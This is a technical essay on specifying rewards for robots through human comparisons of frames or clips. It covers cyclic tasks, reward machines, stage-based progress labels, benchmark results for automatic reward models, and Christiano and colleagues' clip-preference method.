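| Change in score, no discounting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
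| Discounted change in score, γ = 0.99 | −0.032 | −0.032 | −0.032 |

If the score is the reward, the robot gets the most reward by standing still in D, which scores 0.8 per timestep, while a stride averages 0.5. Other scores have the same problem, because the average over a stride can't exceed the highest score in it. If the robot would fall over when holding D, with one foot in the air, it could rock between C and D for an average of 0.7.

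If the reward is the change in score, a robot gets the same total reward for walking forwards, walking backwards or not walking at all, because the gains and losses in score cancel over each stride. The same cancellation stops an arm from gaining reward by dropping a block and picking it up again.

There are three ways to answer the argument. One is to deny that a later phase is closer to success. An annotator who takes the question literally could say that all four phases are equally close, which is consistent but doesn't reward the robot for moving. Another is to deny that the robot is back where it started. If it is crossing a room, it may be a metre further on at the second A, and a score can rise with distance. The third is to include velocity in the state, so that people can rank a robot stepping through A above one standing in A. This also gives a consistent order, but people can't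 see the difference in a single frame, and they would be judging whether the robot is walking rather than how close it is to success.

### Splitting the answers into a score and a cycle

People's answers about a gait may contain some information that a score can represent. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) present a method, often called HodgeRank, for separating this information from the rest. They developed it for data such as film ratings, but it applies to any set of pairwise comparisons.

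Suppose the robot lurches whenever its left foot lands, so people like phase A less. The net preference in the table is the share of people who choose the later phase minus the share who choose the earlier one.

| Pair | Choose the later phase | Net preference | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 95% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B, then C | 75% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C, then D | 75% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
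| D, then A | 55% | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

Differences between scores must add up to zero around a loop, because the loop ends at the score it started from. These net preferences add up to 2.0. With one loop and equally many judgments of each pair, the cyclic part is the average, 2.0 / 4 = 0.5, and the remainder adds up to zero. (Larger sets of comparisons need a least-squares regression, which finds the scores that come closest to the answers.)

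The score part gives A a score of 0 and each of the other phases a score of 0.4. A reward model could learn from this that A looks bad, which is a real opinion about the gait. But the direction of the stride is entirely in the cyclic part, which makes up about three quarters of the total sum of squares (1.00 out of 1.32). When the comparisons are unanimous, the score part is zero.

Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic part to check a ranking, and they advise against trusting any ranking of the whole set when that part is large. They also note that cycles needn't come from mistakes, since even one person who judges by several criteria can produce them. When annotators compare moments in a gait, the cycle is what they are trying to convey.

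A simpler check that looks for contradictions among groups of three could miss this. If people compare only neighbouring phases, they never judge all three pairs in any group of three. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with six items whose comparisons are consistent in every triangle but contradictory around the outer loop.

They also draw a parallel with trade. In a consistent market, nobody can profit by trading one good for a second, the second for a third, and the third for the first. A reward for stirring has to break this rule, because the robot should make a net gain in reward each time the spoon goes round.

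### Three kinds of cycle

Many repetitive jobs escape the contradiction, depending on what has changed after each repetition.

- **A pure cycle** changes nothing that matters. A robot that walks on a treadmill, or stirs a sauce only to keep it from sticking, is back in the same state after each turn. No ranking of its poses can tell it to keep going.
- **A cycle that leaves a trace** changes something people can see. Each wipe removes some dirt from a table, and each stride across a room brings the robot closer to the far wall. People can rank frames by the dirt or the distance and ignore the position of the arm or legs.
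- **A counted cycle** has to stop after a certain number of repetitions, as in "shake the bottle three times." Having done two shakes is closer to success than having done one, so an order exists, but the bottle looks the same after both. The reward model needs to remember the count.

The same repeated motion can leave a lasting change in one task but not in another. Whisking eggs turns them frothy, but stirring a sauce that is already smooth may not change it. Walking across a room is easier to specify than walking on a treadmill because the robot's position in the room changes, even if its legs move in exactly the same way.

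### Rewarding a robot for reaching a place

A legged robot can learn to walk without any reward for its stride. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal in simulation to reach a target one to five metres away. Each episode lasted six seconds, and the robot received its task reward only in the last second. If it was d metres from the target, the reward was

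1 / (1 + d²)

The value is 1 at the target, 0.5 a metre away and about 0.04 five metres away. The simulator measured the distance, but people could put the frames in much the same order by comparing them.

Rudin and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. One was the usual approach of rewarding the robot for matching a commanded velocity. The other gave the distance reward at every timestep, much as Cabi and colleagues do with their progress scores. The table shows the hardest terrain on which each robot succeeded in at least 95% of simulated attempts.

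| Terrain | Commanded velocity | Distance at every timestep | Distance in the last second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, height of each step | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |
| Obstacles, length | 0.35 m | None | 0.85 m |

A robot that has to keep a constant velocity can't easily slow down before a jump or stop to climb. Rewarding distance at every timestep removes that restriction but penalises detours, which probably explains the failure with obstacles. Straight-line distance is a poor measure of progress around an obstacle. People could do better by ranking a position beside the obstacle above one directly in front of it, even though the one in front is nearer the target.

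The robots also developed different gaits. With a commanded velocity, ANYmal trotted, which keeps its body moving at a nearly constant speed. With the reward in the last second, it moved diagonally in a three-phase stride in which the right hind leg touched the ground first, then the left hind and right front legs together, and finally the left front leg. This cycle emerged because repeated steps are an effective way to cross the ground, although nobody had ranked the phases or told the robot to repeat them.

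The goal of reaching the target leaves much of how the robot walks unspecified, so Rudin and colleagues added separate penalties for high joint torques, collisions, abrupt changes of action and hard foot impacts, which are noisy and can damage the motors. They also had to make the final reward last long enough, because otherwise the robot threw itself at the target at the last moment.

Discounting also made it worthwhile for the robot to wait. The penalties were larger while it was walking, so it could reduce their discounted total by standing still and then running to the target just before the deadline. Rudin and colleagues added a penalty for standing still more than half a metre from the target. Each training run still produced a robot that preferred to walk in one direction, which varied from run to run. The robot turned round when it needed to go another way, because reaching the target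 did not require it to learn to walk sideways or backwards.

Comparing frames by distance to the target doesn't show whether a person wants the robot to face forwards or take even steps. They would need to express these preferences in another way, perhaps by comparing clips of different gaits.

Rudin and colleagues also found a way to keep the robot walking. The policy receives the target's position and the remaining time as inputs. When they kept the target three metres ahead of the robot and the remaining time constant, the robot walked continuously, though it had never trained this way. A shorter remaining time made it walk faster.

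### Counting strokes and shakes

The trace is often too faint to see, or there isn't one. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists repetitive tasks as a limitation of its reward model, because similar-looking states can occur at different levels of progress.

The model needs one video of a successful attempt. It compares the robot's last few frames with short clips from that video, finds the best match, and uses that clip's position in the video as the robot's progress. The robot receives a reward of 1 whenever a confident match puts its progress above its previous highest, and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the robot folded clothes successfully in 25 of 30 attempts after 90 practice episodes, compared with 7 when it was rewarded only for success.

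Suppose the video shows three shakes of a bottle, with the bottle going up in the clips at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. When the robot first raises the bottle, all three clips match about equally well. If the model picks the one at 75%, the robot gets a single reward and most of the task already counts as done. If it picks the one at 25% every time, the later shakes earn nothing. In a pure cycle, the robot would soon stop earning rewards because it could never exceed its previous best.

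Yang and colleagues play some training clips backwards and train the model not to match them with the originals. This helps the model distinguish a bottle going up from one going down, but not the first shake of the bottle from the third.

In *CycleManip*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained robots by imitation to repeat an action a set number of times, following commands such as "shake the bottle three times." Earlier methods mostly choose the next action from the current image or a few recent ones, so a robot in the middle of a task can't tell whether to continue or stop.

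Their policy receives every past movement of the robot's hand, which takes little compute to process because each movement is just a few numbers. It also receives six visual observations from across the attempt, spaced more closely towards the present. The network also learns to predict how much of the attempt has passed, to the nearest tenth. This is useful in hammering, for example, because the demonstrated action is nearly the same before each blow, so imitation alone does little to teach the network to distinguish the second blow from the fourth.

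In simulation, an attempt counted as successful only if the robot made the right number of repetitions. Wei and colleagues report success rates of 86% for hammering a block and 95% for shaking a bottle. The best earlier method for each task reached 23% and 19%. They also ran 16 attempts at each task on real robots:

| What the policy used | Hammering: successes | Hammering: average error in count | Shaking: successes | Shaking: average error in count |
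|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short window of recent observations | 6 | 1.12 | 2 | 3.81 |
| Longer history | 10 | 0.50 | 5 | 1.31 |
| Longer history and progress prediction | 15 | 0.13 | 11 | 0.38 |

The difference between 2 and 5 successes could easily be chance, but the improvement from the top row to the bottom is too large for that. Some of this improvement may not come from counting, because the same system also did better on tasks without repetition, such as handing over a block, where it succeeded 96% of the time and the best earlier method 70%. The fall in counting errors is more specific evidence that the history helped the robot keep count.

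These results show that the robot's past movements contain the missing information and that a network can use it with little overhead. They don't show that people's comparisons can teach a robot to count, because none of this work involves a learned reward. Progress through three shakes is hard to judge from one frame but much easier to estimate from the whole attempt. A reward model could receive the same history, and the annotator, who can watch the whole video, should be able to count the shakes easily.

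### Rewards that can express a cycle

The simplest fix for a pure cycle is to reward transitions between poses. The robot gets 1 for each transition from A to B, B to C, C to D or D to A, and −1 for each transition in the opposite direction. A stride forwards then totals 4, a stride backwards −4, and standing still 0. This reward doesn't depend on earlier strides, so it is still Markov. The limit on pure cycles therefore comes from scoring individual poses, and other Markov rewards can avoid it.

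People could provide these judgments by looking at two successive frames and saying whether the robot has moved forwards or backwards through its stride. The frames have to be close enough together to show the direction. If the camera records only every second phase, the sequence A, C, A, C looks the same in both directions. At ten frames a second, this happens when the robot takes five strides a second. Rewarding each transition also encourages the robot to walk faster, so this reward alone is not enough for a task with a required pace.

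A phase clock can set the pace. It is a number that runs from 0 to 1 once per stride and then restarts, and both the policy and the reward model receive it as an input. Suppose the clock goes through phases A, B, C and D in turn, and the robot earns a reward of 1 whenever its own phase matches the clock's. If the robot starts in D, a stride forwards earns 4, a stride backwards earns 2 because two phases happen to match, and standing still in D earns 1.

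The clock also makes comparisons of frames useful again. An annotator can prefer one pose when the clock indicates B and another when it indicates C without contradiction. But someone has to choose the clock's pace. If the robot stumbles and ends up half a stride behind, it loses reward until it catches up, even if continuing at the same pace would be safer. Rudin and colleagues' remaining-time input is a different sort of clock that counts down to a deadline without fixing the robot's rhythm.

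A task that requires counting cycles needs memory, and a reward machine provides a small amount. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) defines a reward machine as an automaton with a finite number of memory states. Events in the world move it from one memory state to another, and each memory state has its own reward function. The policy can see the current memory state, so the state it acts on includes the relevant history. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that this makes a history-dependent reward Markov.

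If the task is to shake a bottle three times, the machine starts at zero and adds one each time it detects a complete shake. The robot earns a reward if it puts the bottle down when the count is three, and a fourth shake moves the machine to a state in which no reward is available. The machine needs a way to detect shakes. Wei and colleagues already detect them when evaluating their simulated robots by looking for peaks in the bottle's path, and they count hammer blows by detecting contact.

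A reward machine can also run in a loop. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this with a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, which had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 timesteps. It received a reward of 1,000 for each lap, minus a small penalty for using large forces. The robot's position halfway between the points doesn't determine which way it should go, but the machine's state records which point it reached last. With a learning method that made full use of the machine, the robot completed nine laps on average. A standard algorithm that only received the machine's state as an extra input did no better than chance, even after 30 million timesteps.

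This suggests a way to use timestep comparisons for cyclic tasks. The machine divides the loop into two stretches, each with a consistent order. On the way out, positions nearer the far point are closer to success, and on the way back the order is reversed. An annotator could sketch a separate curve for each stretch. Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote their rewards by hand, so their experiments don't test how well this would work with human judgments.

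Treating each stretch as a separate task has a drawback, though. One method learned to reach each point as quickly as possible without considering what came next, so the robot ran into the turn at full speed, overshot, and completed only about six laps. The robot that completed nine had learned to slow down before turning.

The machine's memory is also finite, so it can count to three or to three hundred but can't keep an unlimited count. A standard reward machine gives fixed rewards, which is a poor fit for human judgments because they are noisy. *Stochastic* reward machines relax that restriction. Engineers may not have to design the machine by hand. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) presents an algorithm that can learn one from preferences between sequences of events, so a person could say that three shakes are better than two or four without writing down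 the rule.

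## Manipulation tasks that one frame cannot judge

Cabi and colleagues consider typical object manipulation a good fit for sketching, but many ordinary jobs for a robot arm are less tidy than lifting and stacking. None of these five has a rhythm or a required speed, yet each could cause trouble:

- The arm holds a plug at a bad angle and has to let go of it to get a better grip.
- It puts a book on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over.
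- It puts a bottle opener in a drawer and closes the drawer, which hides the opener.
- It lays a table, and the plate, cup and fork can go down in any order.
- It moves a mug across a desk and mustn't carry it over the laptop.

Timestep comparisons can fail on these tasks because people disagree about the order of the timesteps, because there is no order to agree on, or because the order they agree on leaves out something important.

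### Letting go and losing ground

Suppose the arm has gripped the plug at an angle that keeps it from entering the socket. One frame shows the tilted plug in the gripper, and another shows the plug on the table with the gripper open. The second frame is closer to success, because in the first the arm still has to let go of the plug before it can do anything useful. But people may well disagree about this order, since someone who doesn't notice the tilt will prefer the frame where the arm is already holding the plug.

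The robot can still learn to let go of a tilted plug when annotators rank this pair wrongly. Suppose their mistake leads to scores of 0.5 for the tilted grip, 0.3 for the plug on the table, 0.6 for a good grip and 1 for an inserted plug, and the robot receives the score at every timestep. With 100 timesteps left, holding the tilted plug earns 50 (ignoring discounting). If the arm spends 40 timesteps regrasping and 20 inserting the plug, it earns 12 + 12 + 40 = 64, so a skilled arm does better by letting go. But an arm that lets go and never recovers the plug earns only 30, so holding on is better until the arm can regrasp successfully about 59% of the time. The wrong ranking is therefore most harmful early in training, when the arm most needs to practise regrasping.

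Automatic progress scores differ on this case too. Liang and colleagues explain that a score based on resemblance to the goal can fall during the retreat, while a score learned from elapsed time can rise even if the retreat achieves nothing. Some models list the remaining steps before they give a score, and they can score the retreat as progress if the list includes a regrasp.

The fallen shelf is much easier to judge. In one of the videos that Liang and colleagues collected, a robot putting books back swept a shelved book and the shelf itself off the table. Timestep comparisons suit this task as it stands, because the damage is visible and people would hardly disagree about which frame is worse. An annotator can draw a curve that drops when the shelf falls.

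But whether a robot should lose credit depends on the task. A robot that rings a doorbell and then takes its finger away should keep its credit. Liang and colleagues therefore write a rule for each part of a task. The robot loses credit for a placement that has to last if something undoes it, but it keeps credit for a required action after it moves on. Ringing the doorbell is harder to judge from a single frame than a placement, because a robot standing at the door looks the same before and after it rings the bell.

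### Facts outside the picture

Once the drawer is closed, a frame can't show whether the bottle opener is inside or on the floor behind the camera. People who watch the whole video will agree about where it is, but those who see only the last frame should answer "I don't know".

A reward model that scores single frames can't give that answer, and Cabi and colleagues' success loss shows what it will do instead. The loss pushes successful frames up to 0.9 and all others down to 0.7. Suppose the opener really is inside in 60% of the sketched frames of a closed drawer. The model has to give all these frames the same score r, and between 0.7 and 0.9 its average loss is

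0.6 × (0.9 − r) + 0.4 × (r − 0.7) = 0.26 − 0.2r

This is lowest at r = 0.9, so the model will treat every closed drawer as a success, and the arm can get the full reward for closing an empty one. If most of the sketched drawers were empty, the model would assign 0.7 instead, and the arm would get no extra reward for putting the opener inside first. Better annotators wouldn't help in either case, because the curves were already right.

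Even the full video may not show that a plug has stopped a millimetre short of its proper depth. People know that a fully seated plug is better than a nearly seated one, but they can't apply that ordering if they can't see the gap. The practical solution is to measure the connection instead of asking people, for instance by checking whether current flows.

The missing fact can also be something the robot did earlier. A soup looks the same before and after a robot salts it, so a reward model without memory can't determine whether adding salt would be progress or a mistake. Zhang and colleagues describe progress in general as a hidden state that depends on earlier actions and completed subgoals.

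Robots can lose track of finished work even when their input includes a record of it. In *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on recordings of real-world manipulation and tested it on simulated arms. At each turn, the model observes the scene, writes down its current goal, and issues a few movements. In one task, it had to put a can in a basket and lift the basket. It placed the can at turn 2, but by turn 6 it was again giving its goal as placing the can. It moved on to the basket at turn 14, switched to an irrelevant shoe at turn 35, and never lifted the basket.

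The model's input included the history of the interaction, so a lack of data alone doesn't explain the mistake. Guo and colleagues attribute it to errors in estimating the state of the task and suggest keeping an explicit record of completed subtasks. If the can was visible in the basket, poor vision could also be part of the explanation. This model chooses actions rather than supplying rewards, but a reward model that made the same mistake would reward the robot for returning to subtasks it had already completed.

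### Several orders of work

Three items can be placed on a table in six orders, but this is mostly not a problem for a method that needs one order, because we can rank every arrangement by how many items are still missing. A table with only the plate ranks equal to a table with only the cup, and both rank below a table with two items.

An annotator who always starts with the plate may rank the plate-only table higher, and one who starts with the cup may rank the cup-only table higher. If the two habits are equally common, a model trained on both sets of answers will correctly score the tables about equally. Sketching may never compare the two tables, because the ranking loss compares frames from the same episode, and an attempt that starts with the plate never passes through the cup-only table.

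Tasks that forbid some orders of steps cause more trouble. Suppose the robot has to wash a chopping board before slicing tomatoes on it. The final frame can look the same whether the robot washed the board or only wiped it. People agree on which attempt is right, but a ranking of the final frames does not account for whether the robot washed the board.

### Rules about how the arm moves

In the laptop example, a single frame does show the problem, because the mug of coffee is above the keyboard. But annotators have to say which moment is closer to success, and a mug halfway across the desk is closer than one that hasn't moved. They can all agree on this ranking, even though it omits the rule they care about, that the robot shouldn't carry coffee over the laptop.

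We could tell them to give every frame with the mug over the laptop the lowest possible score. Suppose an episode lasts 200 timesteps, every other frame's score is the share of the route completed, and the score is also the reward. The direct route takes 20 timesteps, and the mug is over the laptop for the middle eight. The route around the laptop takes 30.

| Route | Score on the way | Score afterwards | Total |
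|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, laptop ignored | 10.5 | 180 | 190.5 |
| Direct, zero over the laptop | 6.3 | 180 | 186.3 |
| Around the laptop | 15.5 | 170 | 185.5 |

Even with zeros, the arm gets a higher total by carrying the coffee over the keyboard. If the laptop were slightly wider, so that crossing it took ten timesteps, the direct route would total about 185.3 and the arm would go around. The laptop's width should not decide the route. Rewarding the discounted change in score is worse, because the zeros then have no effect on which route is best.

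The rule "don't press hard" has the same problem, and violations are harder to see. A frame can show that a sponge has been flattened, but a glass looks the same under a light touch and a dangerously hard one. A force sensor with a limit would express the rule more directly.

People notice unsafe behaviour when they judge what the robot did as a whole. Liang and colleagues cite a real-robot study by Tian, Wu and Bajcsy in which learned reward models gave too much reward to unsafe or superficially correct behaviour that human evaluators rejected.

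### How machine judges handle these cases

Liang and colleagues built *RRM-Bench-1K* to test automatic reward models on similar situations. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, with up to three cameras on each attempt. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures are real. The 27 evaluators are all machines: 19 built to judge robots, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and one that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

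Annotators produced the answer key by marking when the robot completed, failed or undid part of the task in each attempt. Models proposed some of these events, and the annotators checked them against the video and added any that were missing. A program then turned the events into a score for the state of the task over time. A separate score added up the actions the robot had completed. When the bookshelf fell, the state score dropped to 0, but the action score stayed at 0.25. The two scores had different final values in more than a third of the attempts.

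Four groups of videos, called contrast suites, separate what earns credit from what usually comes with it:

| Suite | Earns credit | Looks similar | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | The robot wipes a stain away | The rag crosses the table but the stain remains | Score the clean table higher |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | The product goes into the right basket | The product goes into the wrong basket | Score the right basket higher |
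| Persistence/Reversal | A shelved book stays on the shelf | The book goes on the shelf, then the shelf falls | Lower the score at the fall |
| Visibility | The camera shows the opener going into the drawer | Another camera shows only the front of the drawer | Decline to judge, or become less certain |

The robot makes almost the same movements whether or not the stain disappears, so a model that scores movement rather than the result will rate the two attempts alike. Comparing a book that stays put with one that falls tests whether a model updates its score over time. Both robots completed the placement, but only a model that follows the current state will lower its score after the fall. In one video, a robot went through the motions of watering a plant without watering it, and six of the nine models whose scores Liang and colleagues plotted kept their score level or raised it.

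The best evaluators judged finished attempts quite well. On 28 tasks whose attempts ended in different states, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, versus 44% for a random choice. Following the task from one second to the next was much harder. The task's state changed in 17,381 one-second steps, and in just under 10% of those (1,702) it got worse. The table shows how several evaluators did with a single camera.

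| Evaluator | Share of falls it recognised | Share of its reported falls that were real | Correlation with elapsed time in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown two frames | 36% | 33% | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole sequence | 24% | 74% | 0.90 |
| SOLE-R1 | 49% | 15% | 0.68 |
| VLAC-Cut | 27% | 28% | 0.70 |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% | 0.83 |
| RoboReward | 4% | 21% | 0.81 |
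| A clock that ignores the video | 0% | – | 1.00 |

The clock gets a perfect result in the last column because any score that rises steadily with time does well there. RoboReward also does well there, but it misses nearly every fall. It is better at identifying successful attempts. Of the tenth of attempts it scored highest, 93% were complete, compared with 47% of a random selection. Someone could use it to choose which recordings to keep, but a robot trained on its moment-by-moment scores would rarely get a signal that it had just lost progress.

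From results like these, Liang and colleagues conclude that scores given throughout an attempt follow elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. In 131 attempts where the robot lost ground or didn't finish, 17 of the 27 evaluators gave scores that correlated better with elapsed time than with the true state most of the time. The gap was small, though, with a median difference between the two correlations of at most 0.05 for every evaluator. The models respond to both the task and the passage of time.

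General-purpose models recognised falls after a dropped object far more often than they reported falls in general, but after a placement in the wrong location they barely exceeded that general rate. A dropped block is visibly a setback, but a judge has to check the instruction to see that a product is in the wrong basket. Robometer recognised 55% of the 66 one-second steps in which something already achieved was lost. This is encouraging, but those steps came from only seven attempts.

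Hiding the decisive view made 24 of 26 evaluators less accurate. In the drawer video, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which faced the drawer front. A low score is a reasonable guess if the model never saw the opener go in, but a robot in training will treat that score as a failure. No evaluator could report that it lacked the evidence to judge. More cameras helped some evaluators. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared moments using three cameras together, its score for detecting falls rose from 0.35 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect.

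None of these figures measures how well people compare frames. The two-frame test comes closest to a timestep comparison, but the frames were a second apart and labelled "before" and "after", and the model had no option to abstain. The human annotators had the whole video, and their marks formed the answer key, so the benchmark can't measure their mistakes. People may be far better than these models at spotting the wrong basket, but they can't see inside a closed drawer either, so only the results about missing evidence can be applied to people with any confidence.

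### Splitting a shirt into stages

Folding a T-shirt has a visible goal and a sensible order, which is to pick up the shirt, flatten it and then fold it. But flattening may take one movement or twenty, depending on how the shirt landed. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this variation makes labels unreliable when they treat a frame's position in the recording as its progress.

In one recording, a person might spend 5 seconds picking up the shirt, 10 flattening it and 60 folding it, while in another these stages take 5, 155 and 40 seconds. The flattened shirt is then labeled 0.2 in the first recording (15 of 75 seconds) and 0.8 in the second (160 of 200 seconds). Chen and colleagues report labels that vary over this range for a fully flattened shirt. A reward model trained on them receives contradictory labels for the same state of the shirt.

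Their remedy is to have people mark where each stage begins and ends. They then work out the average share of a recording that each stage takes up. If ᾱₖ is the average share of stage k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the sum of the shares of the stages before it, a frame in stage k gets the label

Pₖ₋₁ + ᾱₖ × (fraction of stage k completed)

Folding takes up 80% of one recording above and 20% of the other, an average of 50%, so the label for a flat shirt is 0.5 in both. A frame halfway through the time spent flattening gets about 0.27 in both.

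These stage boundaries also imply timestep comparisons. Every frame of folding ranks above every frame of flattening, even in a different recording, because all annotators use the same boundaries. The ranking loss in reward sketching never compares frames from different recordings.

Within a stage, the label still rises with time, even while someone fumbles with the shirt for two minutes without making progress. The error can't exceed that stage's share, so shorter stages lower the limit but require more marking.

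SARM's reward model uses one network to estimate the stage and another to estimate progress within it. Both take a sequence of frames and joint readings as input. Chen and colleagues tested the model on 36 attempts by a real robot, 12 each of successes, partial successes and failures. It classified 35 correctly, compared with 27 for ReWiND, an earlier model based on frame position.

They then used the reward model to improve imitation. The robot had 200 hours of demonstrations of mixed quality, and training gave more weight to stretches in which the model predicted progress. All the policies started from the same pretrained robot model. Each had 12 attempts at folding a flat shirt and 12 at starting from a crumpled one:

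| How the robot learned | From flat | From crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation, all demonstrations | 1 of 12 (8%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| Plain imitation, only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 of 12 (58%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| Imitation weighted by ReWiND | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Imitation weighted by SARM | 10 of 12 (83%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |

The improvement over plain imitation with the same demonstrations is far too large to be chance. The advantage over ReWiND is less certain, since 8 successes against 3 could plausibly be luck in so few attempts. Halfway through training, the numbers were 7 and 6 for SARM and 1 and 1 for ReWiND, which makes luck less likely. The short demonstrations are also a tougher comparison than the 8% suggests, since discarding slow recordings was enough to raise success to 58% when the shirt started flat. Discarding them did not help with crumpled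 shirts, perhaps because careful flattening takes time.

In these tests, the reward model selected which human actions to copy. The robot didn't search for behaviour that would maximise the model's score, so the results don't show whether the score would remain reliable if it did.

*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) uses stages in furniture assembly for a similar reason. The paper found that earlier reward models gave too much reward for picking up a table leg and too little for inserting and tightening it. Its model infers the current subtask from several recent images, because one image doesn't fully describe the state of the task, and then gives a reward suited to that subtask, so that the easily visible step doesn't dominate.

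Stage labels also depend on assumptions. Chen and colleagues discarded recordings that lacked the full sequence of subtasks, so their labels would suit laying a table, which people can do in any order, only if the protocol allowed for different orders. They also left out recordings with serious mistakes and taught the model about lost progress by playing frames backwards. Without the reversed frames, the model judged only 30 of the 36 attempts correctly. But as Liang and colleagues point out, a real dropped object falls forwards in time, so reversed video is an imperfect substitute.

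Stage labels don't replace memory either. A model that infers the stage from a sequence of frames may be unable to tell whether the soup has been salted once the salting is no longer in that sequence.

### Sorting the tasks

The claim about typical manipulation holds if "typical" means that you can see from the objects how much of the task is done. Shelving books, laying a table and recovering a dropped block all meet this condition, even though the robot may lose progress or choose its own order. Regrasping the plug also meets it, provided the camera shows the tilt and the annotators know that a tilted plug won't go in.

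Comparisons of timesteps can specify folding laundry and assembling furniture once someone has split the tasks into stages, because the stages give the same situation the same value in every recording. Closing the drawer and salting the soup also benefit from a split, but they need a record of each completed stage. A detector could register the opener when the gripper releases it in the open drawer, and the reward model could retain that fact after the drawer closes. A reward machine, like those for counting shakes, could hold the record, but it would need a way to correct it if the opener falls out.

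Checking whether the plug is fully seated requires a sensor, because nobody can tell by looking. People can see what went wrong with the mug and the unwashed chopping board, but they need to watch the robot work and answer a question about how it did the job.

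## Comparing pieces of behaviour instead of moments

People can judge how the robot did the job by comparing two short clips and choosing the one with the better behaviour. If the arm is carrying the full cup, they can see how fast the cup moves, so they can prefer the slow carry without having to call it closer to success. Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks on such answers in 2017, and most later methods use their formula or a variation on it.

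### From a choice between clips to a reward

Christiano and colleagues' system runs three processes at the same time. The policy controls the robot, a program picks pairs of clips from the robot's recent behaviour for a person to compare, and the reward model trains on the answers collected so far. People therefore keep judging whatever the latest reward model has led the robot to do. When the researchers used only answers from the start of training, the results could be odd. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

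To predict a person's choice, they use the Bradley–Terry model with totals in place of single scores. Let R₁ be the sum of the reward model's outputs over the first clip, and R₂ the sum over the second. The probability that the person prefers the first clip is

1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

Suppose each clip shows two seconds of the arm carrying the cup, or 20 timesteps. The cup moves at 10 cm/s in one clip and 30 cm/s in the other. At first the reward model gives 0.10 to each slow timestep and 0.15 to each fast one. The person picks the slow clip. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to this choice, so training changes the rewards to make the choice more probable:

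| | Total for the slow clip | Total for the fast clip | Predicted chance of choosing slow | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 3.0 | 27% | 1.31 |
| After training | 3.2 | 1.8 | 80% | 0.22 |

Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability at 95%, so a few careless answers can't force the reward model into extreme scores.

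The reward model can learn to give the slow carry a higher total reward only if its input distinguishes a slow timestep from a fast one. For the simulated robots, it received measurements that reflect velocity as well as position. With single images as input, the person's choice would teach it the wrong reward. In two seconds the slow cup covers the first 20 cm of the route and the fast one covers all 60, so the model would have to lower the reward for positions near the tray to give the slow clip the higher total.

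Comparing totals also constrains how much better one state is than another. In one task, a simulated arm had to keep its tip close to a red dot. Christiano and colleagues told raters that being near for a while and far for a while was worse than staying at an intermediate distance. If the mixed clip is half near and half far, a reward that agrees with this must put the intermediate distance more than halfway up the scale from far to near. Comparisons of single frames could only establish that near is better than intermediate and intermediate is better than far.

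### Running robots and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, five of which involved moving across the ground or through water. For most of the eight tasks, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description, then compared pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. With 700 comparisons, which take 35 to 60 minutes at that pace, the robots performed almost as well as robots trained on the simulator's true reward.

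Human answers were at least half as efficient as answers that a program computed from the true reward, and at best equally efficient, except on a four-legged "ant", where they did better. The team had asked people to prefer clips in which the ant was standing upright, which apparently helped it learn. Small differences don't mean much, because the human results come from a single run of each task and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the tasks.

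The simulator had no reward for the next two behaviours. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, and they present videos of the results but no success rates.

A series of backflips is a cyclic task, so no ordering of Hopper's poses can specify it. A forward flip also passes through much the same poses in the opposite order. People can see the direction of the spin in a clip, and a reward that depends on velocity can express it, much as a reward for transitions between poses does for walking. Clips have less of an advantage over single frames for running across the ground, because a frame can show how far the robot has got.

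### What a clip costs

Christiano and colleagues found clips more helpful than single states in a test where a program answered the questions. The program used the true reward, so it could take velocity into account even at a single timestep. The test therefore measures how much more information each answer carries when the clip is longer. People shown single images also could not have seen the motion, so the gap would probably have been wider for them.

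Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain point, the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the team tried to choose the shortest clips in that range.

Even so, a choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information, so a person who takes three to five seconds per choice provides at most 12 to 20 bits a minute. Sketching a curve for an episode of 200 timesteps takes 40 seconds at 300 frames a minute. If we read the curve at only ten points, to the nearest tenth, it contains up to 35 bits, or about 50 bits a minute. The true figure is lower because neighbouring points on a curve tend to be similar, but sketching still seems to provide more information per minute than choosing between clips.

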